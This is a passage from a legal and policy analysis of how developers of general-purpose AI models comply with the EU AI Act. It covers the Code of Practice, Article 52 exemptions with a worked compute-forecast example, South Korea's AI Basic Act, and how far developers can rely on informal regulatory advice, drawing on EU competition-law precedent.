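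This offered less protection from fines than it seems to, because the Commission could not fine anyone that year, whether or not they had signed. It was more useful for cooperation. The AI Office offered to work closely with companies, especially with signatories, so that they could release models in the EU without delay. A signatory could also admit that a procedure was unfinished without appearing to break its commitments.

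The European Commission said that, despite the leniency, the duties applied from the first day, and that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce them with fines against any provider that was not fully compliant by then. The arrangement benefited signatories that used the year to finish their risk frameworks, but any that put the work off still had the same duties as everyone else in August 2026.

Some allowances also apply to providers that do not sign. Every provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission also promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model in the EU, and it plans to take into account how new the external model evaluation industry is.

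### Complying without signing

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and argue that they are adequate, and the European Commission decides whether they are. The Commission expects the company to explain how each measure achieves compliance, and suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

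In practice, a company that hasn't signed would compare its own measures with the Code line by line. Where they match, it can say so. Where they differ, it has to explain why its approach works as well, and where it has no equivalent measure, why the law doesn't require one. Under the Code, for instance, signatories allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk among their staff. A non-signatory organized differently would have to show who handles each responsibility, or why it doesn't need someone to.

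So the Code becomes the standard for comparison even for companies that don't sign it. A non-signatory can depart from a measure that suits it badly, but it has to study the measure closely enough to justify departing from it. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models throughout each model's lifecycle. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how such a company works and will typically need more detail, including about changes to its models.

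Companies don't have to sign the Code, since the Act expressly allows other means of compliance and the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity. The US administration therefore overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in August 2025. But only companies that don't sign have to write and defend a separate compliance case, and the regulator that judges it helped to oversee the Code's drafting.

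The extra work may still be worth it for some developers. A company with a mature safety program built around its own framework might find it cheaper to explain that program than to rebuild it. A small company will usually find it cheaper to follow the code.

### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including most of the leading Western developers, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The first list had no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and the large Chinese developers were still missing in September 2026. Any of them that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to show compliance by other means.

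Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters had reported it would in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach". The Commission accepted the partial signature. Its general position is that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help with the duties that chapter covers but keeps it for the others.

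xAI's choice makes some sense. The duty to manage systemic risk is the vaguest in this part of the Act, so a recognized list of measures is most useful there. A company can more easily work out for itself what documentation the Act requires.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

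| | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright policy | Can rely on the Code | Must justify its own measures | Must justify its own measures |
| Managing systemic risk | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must justify its own measures |
| What the AI Office mainly checks | Adherence to the Code | Adherence on safety; its own measures on the rest | Its own measures |
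| Information requests | Probably fewest | Probably more on documentation and copyright | Probably most |
| Possible credit against a fine | For all three chapters | For safety and security | None promised |

The duties are the same in all three columns. If the three companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, they would all be breaking the same article and would face the same maximum fine as a percentage of turnover.

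### What the safety and security chapter asks for

The safety and security chapter is the most demanding of the three and applies only to the small group of companies with systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and control the most serious risks from its models. The company defines its own risk tiers in the framework, based largely on what a model can do, and decides which level of risk it will accept. It then writes a Model Report on each model, applying the framework to that model's test results and safeguards, with lighter duties for models similar to ones it has already assessed. The company sends both documents to the AI Office.

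In effect, each signatory writes its own capability triggers. A tier might begin where a model can give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon, and the framework would then require stronger safeguards before release. Unlike the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, these tiers do not change when competitors improve, and the company can write them down before training.

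The developer still can't know before testing which tier its model will reach, and it now also risks the AI Office deciding that it drew the tiers in the wrong places. Some companies have tried to reduce this risk by explaining their practices in public. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI, a full signatory, described how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

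The Code's wording also raises questions. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared and nearly three months into enforcement, the Publications Office of the EU issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of what Commitment 8 alone means. That commitment deals with who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, which ought to be among the easier subjects because the answer does not depend on what a model can do.

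The commitment has three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. The company must describe the allocation in its framework. Under Measure 8.2, it must give the people who hold these responsibilities appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and for steps to ensure that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

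The study interprets these measures using the usual legal methods. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of each term, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, where its authors found the greatest need for clarification.

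In Kaplow's terms for rules and standards, the Code has replaced one very broad standard with many narrower ones. "Define and allocate four responsibilities" is a much clearer guide to how a company should organize itself than "assess and mitigate systemic risks", which gives almost no guidance on that. A company can do most of the work of allocating responsibilities in a few weeks, even without a model. But the Code also calls for "appropriate" resources and a "healthy" culture, and an official will decide later what those words require. A developer that gives its risk team 2% of its computing power can't tell from them whether the AI Office will consider that enough.

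This gives companies more certainty, because a disagreement about a team's budget is easier to anticipate and cheaper to fix than one about whether the company managed systemic risk at all. The checklist should reduce the uncertainty further, but it is still advice on how to read a voluntary text. A company that met every item would have a strong argument but no guarantee that the AI Office would agree.

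### Beyond the reach of a signature

Some duties under the AI Act itself apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. A provider must still notify the Commission when its model passes the compute threshold, and one based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there. Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content using the Commission's template.

The Code covers general-purpose models, and a company that turns its model into a product has further duties for the resulting AI system. For example, the European Union's 2026 regulation bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this use, or could have foreseen it and failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and adhering to the Code's safety and security chapter is no defense. With some exceptions,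 the AI Office also supervises the systems that a company builds on its own models. A signatory may therefore deal with the same officials under two sets of rules, and the Code helps with only one of them.

Other EU laws still apply in full to companies that sign the code. The copyright chapter helps a signatory show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but not that it trained its model lawfully. An author who believes a signatory copied books without permission can still sue it, and data protection authorities can still investigate it under data protection law.

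Signing also does not block claims for damages. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) concern only how a provider demonstrates compliance with the AI Act, and they do not limit what an injured person can claim under national law. Adherence might help a company show in court that it took care, but a claimant could also point to a public commitment that the company failed to keep. As the eight-hour example suggested, a company that faces large private claims has a reason to do more than a regulator requires.

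Outsiders can also draw the AI Office's attention to a signatory. Under the provisions in Osborne Clarke's text, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. A scientific panel that suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU can alert the Office, which may then demand information or evaluate the model.

Finally, the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a provider challenged a fine, the Court could read Article 55 as requiring more than the Code does, and companies that had followed the Code would then have fallen short of the Act. They would have a good case for leniency over past breaches, but they would still have to change their practices.

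## Can a developer get a binding decision on its model before testing it?

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer can ask the European Commission to exempt a model from classification as a systemic-risk model even though it exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer can apply before training begins, using forecasts in place of test results. The Commission issues a formal, reasoned decision, which the developer can challenge in the EU courts if it loses. Signing the Code of Practice doesn't settle how a model is classified.

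The procedure has serious drawbacks for a developer that wants certainty early. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, and developers whose models stay below the threshold can't use it, even though the law can apply to them.

### Notifying the Commission

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold. Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a developer as knowing this once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold. That will usually be when the developer reserves computing power, before the main training run.

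The notification can be short, giving the estimated compute to two significant figures and explaining how the developer reached the estimate, including any approximations. The estimate must cover more than the main training run. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that compute used to generate synthetic training data counts unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that plans 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training can pass the threshold by using another 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic data that it keeps private.

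Developers file through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the developer.

### What the developer must prove

A developer that wants an exemption presents its arguments with the notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics".

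A developer's most promising argument is that its model will not be as capable as the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission accepts that a model without those capabilities does not present such risks. A developer can also concede that its model is as capable as the most advanced ones and argue that it still poses no systemic risk, but it is hard to think of a model for which this would be true.

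A model stays in scope even if its developer plans to add safeguards. For example, if a model has enough knowledge to help someone build a biological weapon but refuses, the Commission counts the refusal as a way of managing the risk. The developer can still use the safeguards to show that it meets its duties.

A developer that argues its model lacks high-impact capabilities bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Commission assesses whether the developer has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should be easier to exempt than one at 9 × 10^25.

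The wording echoes the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on large online platforms. That law also presumes a company is in scope once it passes numerical thresholds, and lets the company argue that it is an exception. In 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to persuade the Commission and lost its court challenge in 2024. Companies can therefore meet such a demanding test, though the Commission may apply the wording differently to AI.

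Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of the decision and let it respond. The developer can also see the Commission's file, except for other companies' secrets. The final decision must give reasons, whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

The Commission may also consider evidence that arrives after the notification. A developer can therefore file forecasts before training and add test results later. This makes the procedure fairer, but it also gives officials a reason to wait for the results. The developer may then not get a decision before testing.

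### A planned model of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens. Pretraining will take 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating synthetic data beforehand will take another 8 × 10^23, and reinforcement learning afterwards will take 3 × 10^24, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. The developer expects the finished model to be clearly less capable than the best models.

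The developer approves this plan on 11 January 2027, so it must notify the European Commission by 25 January. It files on 22 January. Its notification contains the compute estimate and the calculation behind it. Its case for an exemption contains forecast benchmark scores and the results from smaller models used to make the forecasts. The Commission strongly advises including other facts relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, training methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

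Pretraining starts on 1 March and uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Including the synthetic data, the total passes 10^25 on 16 April, about halfway through the run. The Commission announces its decision on 10 June, and the developer releases the model in the EU on 1 September.

| Date in 2027 | Event | If the Commission accepts | If the Commission rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Developer notifies and argues | No decision yet | No decision yet |
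| 1 March | Pretraining starts | Prudent to begin risk assessment and security measures | The same |
| 16 April | Total compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties |
| 10 June | Developer learns of the decision | Systemic-risk duties end | Systemic-risk duties continue |
| 1 September | Release in the EU | Ordinary duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy | Ordinary and systemic-risk duties |

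The Commission's guidance leaves some doubt about a developer's duties between 1 March and 16 April. Under the guidance, the extra duties apply once a model meets the legal condition, which the Act presumes when the compute passes the threshold. But the duty to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle starts with pretraining. A developer that did nothing until 16 April might have to explain the gap, so a cautious one would start managing risks on 1 March.

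From 16 April the developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft or intrusion. These duties apply for eight weeks even if the Commission eventually accepts the developer's arguments, because the exemption starts only when the developer is notified. By then it will have paid for much of the security and staff it hoped not to pay for.

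The exemption is most useful if the Commission grants it before the model passes the threshold. To do that in this example, the Commission would have to decide within 12 weeks of the filing. Under the Digital Markets Act it normally has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, and a similar limit here would give the developer a decision in time. Article 52 sets no deadline, although EU law gives everyone a general right to a decision within a reasonable time.

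If the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The case would not normally suspend the developer's duties, and it could easily last longer than the model stays on sale.

### Forecasts as legal evidence

Before training, a developer's best evidence is a scaling analysis, which uses small models to predict how a larger one will perform. In the example, the developer trains small models by the same method and gives them a benchmark of difficult questions. The model trained with 10^23 FLOP gets 70% of them wrong, and the one trained with 10^24 gets 56% wrong. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore seems to cut the error rate by a fifth. Pretraining on 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.28 tenfold steps above the larger test model, so the forecast error rate is

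0.56 × 0.8^1.28 = 0.42,

which means a score of 58%. Reinforcement learning added 8 points to the developer's previous model, so it forecasts 66% for the finished one. It estimates that the true score will probably lie between 60% and 72%.

If the best available model scores 78%, even the top of the range is lower. But the legal test refers to "the most advanced models" without specifying how many. Suppose the five leading models score 78%, 76%, 75%, 71% and 65%. The planned model would probably trail the first four and beat the fifth. The developer would have a good case if the Commission counted only the top two or three as the most advanced, but would probably lose if it counted all five.

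A single benchmark can also miss a model's strengths. The definition doesn't specify whether a model must match the leading models at everything or only at something important. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but as good as any at finding software vulnerabilities might well meet the definition, so the developer should forecast results in each field where its model could be dangerous. These forecasts will often be less reliable than those for general benchmarks, because small models may fail a difficult task completely, leaving the developer little evidence of when a larger one will succeed.

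The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by adopting official benchmarks, which the Act lets it do by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. However, the Commission gave criteria for systemic risk lower priority for 2026, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, has nonetheless published six reports on topics such as model capabilities and risk evaluation, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

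A developer that wants an exemption has a reason to forecast low, but the technical details in its filing help the Commission check the forecast. If the developer learns that the Commission granted the exemption based on substantially incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse the decision.

This also gives an honest developer a reason to report its uncertainty. A wide range makes the exemption harder to get but probably safer to rely on afterwards. Suppose a developer's central forecast is 66%, with a range of 60% to 72%, and the finished model scores 71%. If it filed the range, it can argue that the Commission accepted the arguments knowing that 71% was possible. If it filed only the central forecast, 71% looks more like a substantial change in the facts.

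### When the frontier moves

The European Commission assesses whether a planned model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard changes as those models improve.

Progress by other companies mostly helps a developer whose arguments succeed, as long as the developer leaves its model unchanged. If the best score on the benchmark rises from 78% in January to 86% in September, a model forecast to score 66% goes from 12 points behind to 20, which strengthens the developer's case.

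A developer with an exemption can still lose it by improving the model substantially. The Commission can also designate an exempt model later under the wider criteria in Annex XIII, which include its number of users. A model that trails the leaders could therefore lose its exemption by becoming very popular, even if its abilities don't change.

The comparison date works less well for a developer near the frontier. Suppose that in January 2027 the best model scores 78% and the developer's model is forecast to score 80%. The Commission would probably reject the developer's arguments. If the best score has reached 86% by the model's release in September, the model is six points behind, but the rejection still stands. Article 52(5) gives a right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated on Annex XIII criteria, and a rejection is a separate kind of decision.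 The Commission says that a decision may "outline conditions for potential future reassessment", so a developer that receives a draft rejection should ask for such conditions, for example a review if its model falls a stated distance behind the best model.

The capability standard moves, but the compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, so it captures more and more models that are far behind the frontier. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. If most of them trail the frontier, exemptions that the Act calls exceptional could become the norm, and the Commission would have to examine each one separately.

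France and Germany wanted the European Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, though its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

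A higher threshold would spare many developers the procedure. The review adds to the uncertainty for a developer planning a model now, because the developer could spend months arguing for an exemption that a new threshold makes unnecessary.

### The gap below the threshold

Because the compute figure only creates a presumption, a developer with unusually efficient methods could train a systemic-risk model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. That developer needs certainty as much as one just above the threshold, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines provide a way for it to obtain a decision that its model is out of scope.

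Article 52 allows a developer to present arguments against classification only "with its notification", and the notification must show that the model meets the requirement for classification. A developer below the threshold would therefore have to assert that its model was in scope to argue that it wasn't. Oddly, a developer at 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP can demand a reasoned decision, while one at 9.9 × 10^24 can only ask for informal advice. In theory, the second developer could use the procedure if it trained its model slightly longer, but it would then be subject to the extra duties while it waited for a decision.

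The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it designates their models. This gives those developers considerable reassurance, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

But Article 52(1) of the Act requires notification when a model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the duty covers a sufficiently capable model at any level of compute. The Commission's narrower reading, under which only compute currently triggers the duty, would not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

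The difference could matter a great deal to a developer whose model turns out stronger than expected. Suppose that on 1 September 2027 it releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission designates the model on 1 March 2028. If the Commission relies on the criteria in Annex XIII, the extra duties begin when it informs the developer in March. If it treats the developer as having failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model first had high-impact capabilities, and the developer has been in breach for at least six months. On its present reading, the Commission would start the duties in March, but a developer can't obtain a decision that guarantees this.

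Raising the threshold would also widen the gap. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it, according to the figures Kaplan gave in December. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so they would probably still be systemic-risk models in law. Anthropic would lose both the clear signal that they were in scope and the formal procedure for arguing that they were not.

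### Designation and the six-month wait

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outside experts could therefore bring a model below the threshold to the Commission's attention, though the chance of this is probably small.

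Designation is hard to predict because it depends on a broad judgment about a model's capabilities and impact. The European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive". A model well below the threshold could therefore still come into scope if its developer trains it to work independently for long periods.

Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must include "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. In the example above, a developer whose model was designated on 1 March 2028 could apply on 1 September. If the Commission then took three months to confirm the designation, the developer could not apply again until June 2029, by which time it would probably have replaced the model.

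Because reassessment requires new reasons, a developer that thinks the Commission misjudged its model from the start has to go to court instead, and the deadline for that passes well before the six months are up. Reassessment is more useful for a model that was close to the frontier when the Commission designated it and has since fallen far behind.

### No published decisions yet

The Commission has been able to make all these decisions since 2 August 2025, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any, whether accepting or rejecting a developer's arguments or designating a model. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but no official list seems to be available.

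The Commission's visible work has concerned matters other than classification. It sent its first formal information requests in August, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It may also have made classification decisions privately, since Article 52 requires it to publish the list of classified models but not its reasons.

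Developers would benefit from seeing the Commission's reasons. A published decision could show how many leading models count as the most advanced, or how large a gap in benchmark scores is enough, without revealing the applicant's secrets. Private rulings reduce uncertainty only for the applicant, and the first developers to apply will have to guess how the Commission applies its test.

### South Korea's question about use

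South Korea lets companies ask the government a similar question, but about how a system is used. Its AI Basic Act and enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company must assess before deployment whether its system is "high-impact AI", and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an assessment if necessary. Article 33 of the Act sets out the procedure.

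The draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to answer, Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry would consider the system's area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible effect on fundamental rights. If the ministry confirms the system is high-impact, the company must be able to explain the system's results, protect its users, provide for human oversight and document what it has done.

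A company can usually answer these questions about purpose much earlier than a question about capability. If it plans a system to screen job applicants, it knows the purpose before it trains or buys a model, and so does the ministry. Tests may later show that the system is more or less accurate than expected, which could affect how severe the risk is, but they will not change its purpose. The EU procedure depends on capability, which the developer can only forecast. This is partly why the Commission would find a 30-day deadline harder to meet.

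The Korean procedure is less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers may use it for thousands of purposes. A business that builds a hiring or lending service on the model is better placed to ask. South Korea also has separate safety duties for the most powerful models under Article 32. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that applies these duties at 10^26 FLOP, combined with other risk criteria. One system can fall under both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so a decision that it is not high-impact doesn't settle whether the safety duties apply.

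Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for requesting confirmation, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, including after a complaint. A company with a favorable answer would have a strong argument in such an investigation if it had described its system accurately. It is less clear whether the answer would bind the ministry, and a court hearing a claim for damages might well reach its own view.

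Before the process began, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, listed how the draft decree identified high-impact systems among its "serious concerns". There is still little public evidence of how many companies have asked for confirmation in 2026 or how strictly the ministry applies the test.

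## How far can a developer rely on informal advice from a regulator?

The formal procedure under Article 52 settles only whether a model counts as a systemic-risk model. A developer that wants to know whether its planned tests are thorough enough has to ask the AI Office informally, which it can do while the model is still in training. The answer may be very useful for planning, but it is much less useful as a defense because the EU courts hold the Commission only to clear assurances from someone entitled to give them.

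### What the AI Office offers

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, particularly for systemic-risk models. It also expects developers of these models to report to the AI Office proactively, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. The guidelines set out no procedure for this cooperation. They set no deadline for replies, do not promise written ones, and do not specify whether the Commission will stand by its staff's informal advice.

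In the guidelines, the Commission also invites developers that expect trouble complying to tell it early and explain how and when they will comply. This invitation covers only companies that, on 2 August 2025, had trained, were training or were planning a model for later release. A developer that begins planning a model today falls outside that wording, though the general offer of cooperation has no end date.

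Being candid with a regulator carries some risk. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer that writes to ask for help because it can't finish its cyberattack tests before release is also creating evidence that it knew about the gap. The Commission promises to keep the data it obtains confidential, which protects trade secrets from outsiders, but nothing in the guidelines stops it from using an informal disclosure in its own later investigation.

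The guidelines are themselves a form of advice and don't bind developers or the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but it will still assess each case individually and may amend or withdraw them.

### When a developer can hold the Commission to its word

The EU doctrine of legitimate expectations protects some people who relied on what an authority told them. To qualify, the EU courts require them to have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorized and reliable source.

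Informal advice will often fail this test. An official's comment that a developer's testing plan "looks sensible" is too vague. A written statement that the plan for a named model satisfies Article 55 would be precise enough, but an official would typically add that this is a preliminary view and does not commit the Commission, so the assurance would not be unconditional. If a colleague questions the same plan a month later, the assurances are also inconsistent.

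Even a perfect assurance can't override a clear rule. If an official told a developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that it didn't need to notify the Commission, the doctrine would probably give the developer little help, because the Act plainly requires notification. The doctrine is most useful where the law can be read in more than one way. In those cases it may prevent a fine for the time the developer relied on the advice, but the Commission could still require better safeguards from then on.

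The leading case on mistaken advice concerns Schenker and 30 other Austrian freight companies, members of a group set up in 1994 that agreed on prices for consolidated shipments. In 1996 the Austrian Cartel Court declared the group a "minor cartel" under national law, and a specialist law firm also advised that it was legal. Neither opinion protected the companies from a fine under EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013), a press release on the ruling. The Court held that only "precise assurances by the competent authority" could create a legitimate expectation. A private lawyer cannot give such assurances, and neither could the Austrian authorities, because national authorities have no power to decide that a company has not infringed EU competition law.

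Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, had proposed a more generous test, which the Court did not adopt. The European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) describes her test as allowing a company to rely on a national decision if the national body had power to apply EU competition law and had all the relevant information, the decision was not manifestly wrong, and the company acted in good faith.

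The companies had also argued that they were not at fault. Solicitors Journal's *Ignorance is bliss* points out that EU competition law allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. The AI Act has the same requirement. The Court held that a company is at fault if it must have known that its conduct restricted competition, even if it believed the conduct was legal. Competitors who agree on prices almost certainly know that they are restricting competition. A developer that chose one reasonable testing method over another has a stronger argument that it was not at fault, and an official's approval of its method might help show that it was not negligent. No court has yet decided this under the AI Act.

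*Schenker* is partly favorable to developers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission enforces their duties, so advice from its AI Office at least comes from the institution that would enforce them. A letter from a national AI authority would probably not protect a developer from a fine, just as the Austrian court's decision did not protect Schenker.

Published guidelines may offer more protection than a private conversation. In a case about an online travel agency Expedia had set up with the French railways, the Court of Justice considered a Commission notice that exempted agreements between companies with small market shares. According to JD Supra, the Court held that publishing such a notice limits the Commission's own discretion, because departing from it could breach legitimate expectations. The notice did not bind the French regulator, which could still pursue Expedia. Under the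 AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could use this reasoning if the Commission tried to fine it for failing to notify, since the guidelines say that only compute currently triggers the duty to notify.

| What the developer relied on | Could it prevent a fine? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside lawyer's opinion | No, except perhaps as evidence of care | The lawyer can't commit the Commission |
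| A national AI authority's letter | Almost certainly not | Only the Commission enforces these duties |
| A remark by AI Office staff in a meeting | Unlikely | Usually vague or provisional, and hard to prove |
| A specific, unqualified letter from a senior Commission official | Possibly | The official may lack authority, or the facts may change |
| A clear statement in the Commission's guidelines | Probably | The Commission can change it for the future |

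A developer can improve its position by putting its question in writing, describing the model fully and asking for a written reply. If officials will only talk, it can send them a note of the meeting and invite corrections. Their silence would not be an assurance, but the note would show that the developer had taken care.

### The comfort letter

EU competition law has a long record of companies asking a regulator for clearance. From 1962, a company that wanted an exemption for an agreement restricting competition normally had to notify the European Commission, the only body that could grant one. This gave officials information about unfamiliar markets and companies a way to establish that their agreements were valid.

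By 1967, four years after the system began operating, the European Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases, according to its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). A formal exemption required a published notice, consultation with member states and, by the 1990s, translation into 11 languages. From the early 1970s, officials therefore sent "comfort letters", in which a director in the competition department told a company that its agreement either fell outside the prohibition or qualified for exemption.

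By the late 1990s the Commission was sending 150 to 200 comfort letters a year. It closed more than 90% of notifications informally, either with a letter or by filing the case without further action. Formal decisions made up about 6% of all the cases it closed.

The European Commission wrote that the letters had worked very well and were generally accepted. Companies evidently found them useful even though the Court of Justice had ruled in 1980 that they did not bind national courts, which could treat them only as one fact to consider. The Commission also rarely invited comments before sending a letter, so competitors and customers usually had no chance to correct the company's account.

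A comfort letter could also lose its value because of what another company did. In 1985 the German ice-cream maker Schöller received one for its exclusive supply agreements with shops. Mars later tried to enter the German market, found many shops closed to its products and complained. The Commission reopened the case and ruled against the agreements. In 1995 the EU's General Court held that Mars's difficulties were new facts that justified reopening it. An AI developer could face the same problem if another company's model revealed a danger that the developer's own approved tests had missed.

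### Why the Commission stopped answering everyone

The Commission objected to the notification system mainly because of its effect on enforcement. Companies rarely notified the most harmful cartels, so officials spent their time reviewing the agreements that companies did notify. Between 1988 and 1998, the Commission opened only 13% of new cases on its own initiative. An EU advisory committee had warned in 1961, before the system began, that the administrative work could distract the Commission from examining harmful agreements.

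Some companies also notified their agreements to the Commission to delay national proceedings against them. Once the Commission opened its own proceedings, national authorities lost the power to act, and national courts could suspend their cases.

Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements, using court judgments, past decisions and general exemptions for common types of agreement. The Commission argued that four decades of practice had made the law clear enough for them to do so. The AI Act has no comparable body of decisions, so developers have a stronger case for individual advice than companies had in 2004.

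The backlog is also a weaker objection for AI. Even if tens of models pass the compute threshold, as Bertuzzi expected in April 2026, the AI Office will receive far fewer questions than the competition department did, though each may take longer to answer. The distortion of priorities could still recur, because cooperative developers will ask for advice and careless ones may not. A small staff could then easily spend most of its time on the companies that need the least supervision.

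### Guidance letters

After 2004, the European Commission had a notice that let it give guidance on difficult competition questions in limited circumstances, but it had never done so under that notice when it proposed a revision in 2022, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Competition*. It did send a couple of comfort letters during the COVID-19 crisis, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance*. That experience seems to have persuaded the Commission that companies needed more help.

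The replacement is the European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022). A company can ask about an agreement before carrying it out if its plans are far enough along, but the Commission doesn't answer hypothetical questions. The company must provide all the relevant facts and its own legal assessment. Existing law must leave the question unclear, and a public answer must be useful, for example because the investment is large or the practice is likely to spread. Meeting these conditions doesn't entitle a company to a guidance letter.

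The European Commission makes a fairly strong promise to a company that gets a letter. In principle, it will not fine the company for acting on the letter in good faith. The promise does not hold if the facts were wrong or have materially changed, and it doesn't bind national authorities or courts. The Commission can still investigate the practice without first withdrawing the letter.

The company also takes a risk by asking for guidance. It can withdraw its request at any time, but the Commission keeps the information and can use it to start proceedings, so a company with a weak case might do better not to ask. The legal scholar Ünekbas (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, doubted that the new notice improved much on the old one.

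The notice covers only competition law. If the AI Office adopted a similar notice, developers would know who could ask, what they had to disclose and what protection they would get. The letters would be public, apart from business secrets, so other developers could learn from them. But the AI Office's present offer has the advantage that a developer can raise a half-formed plan.

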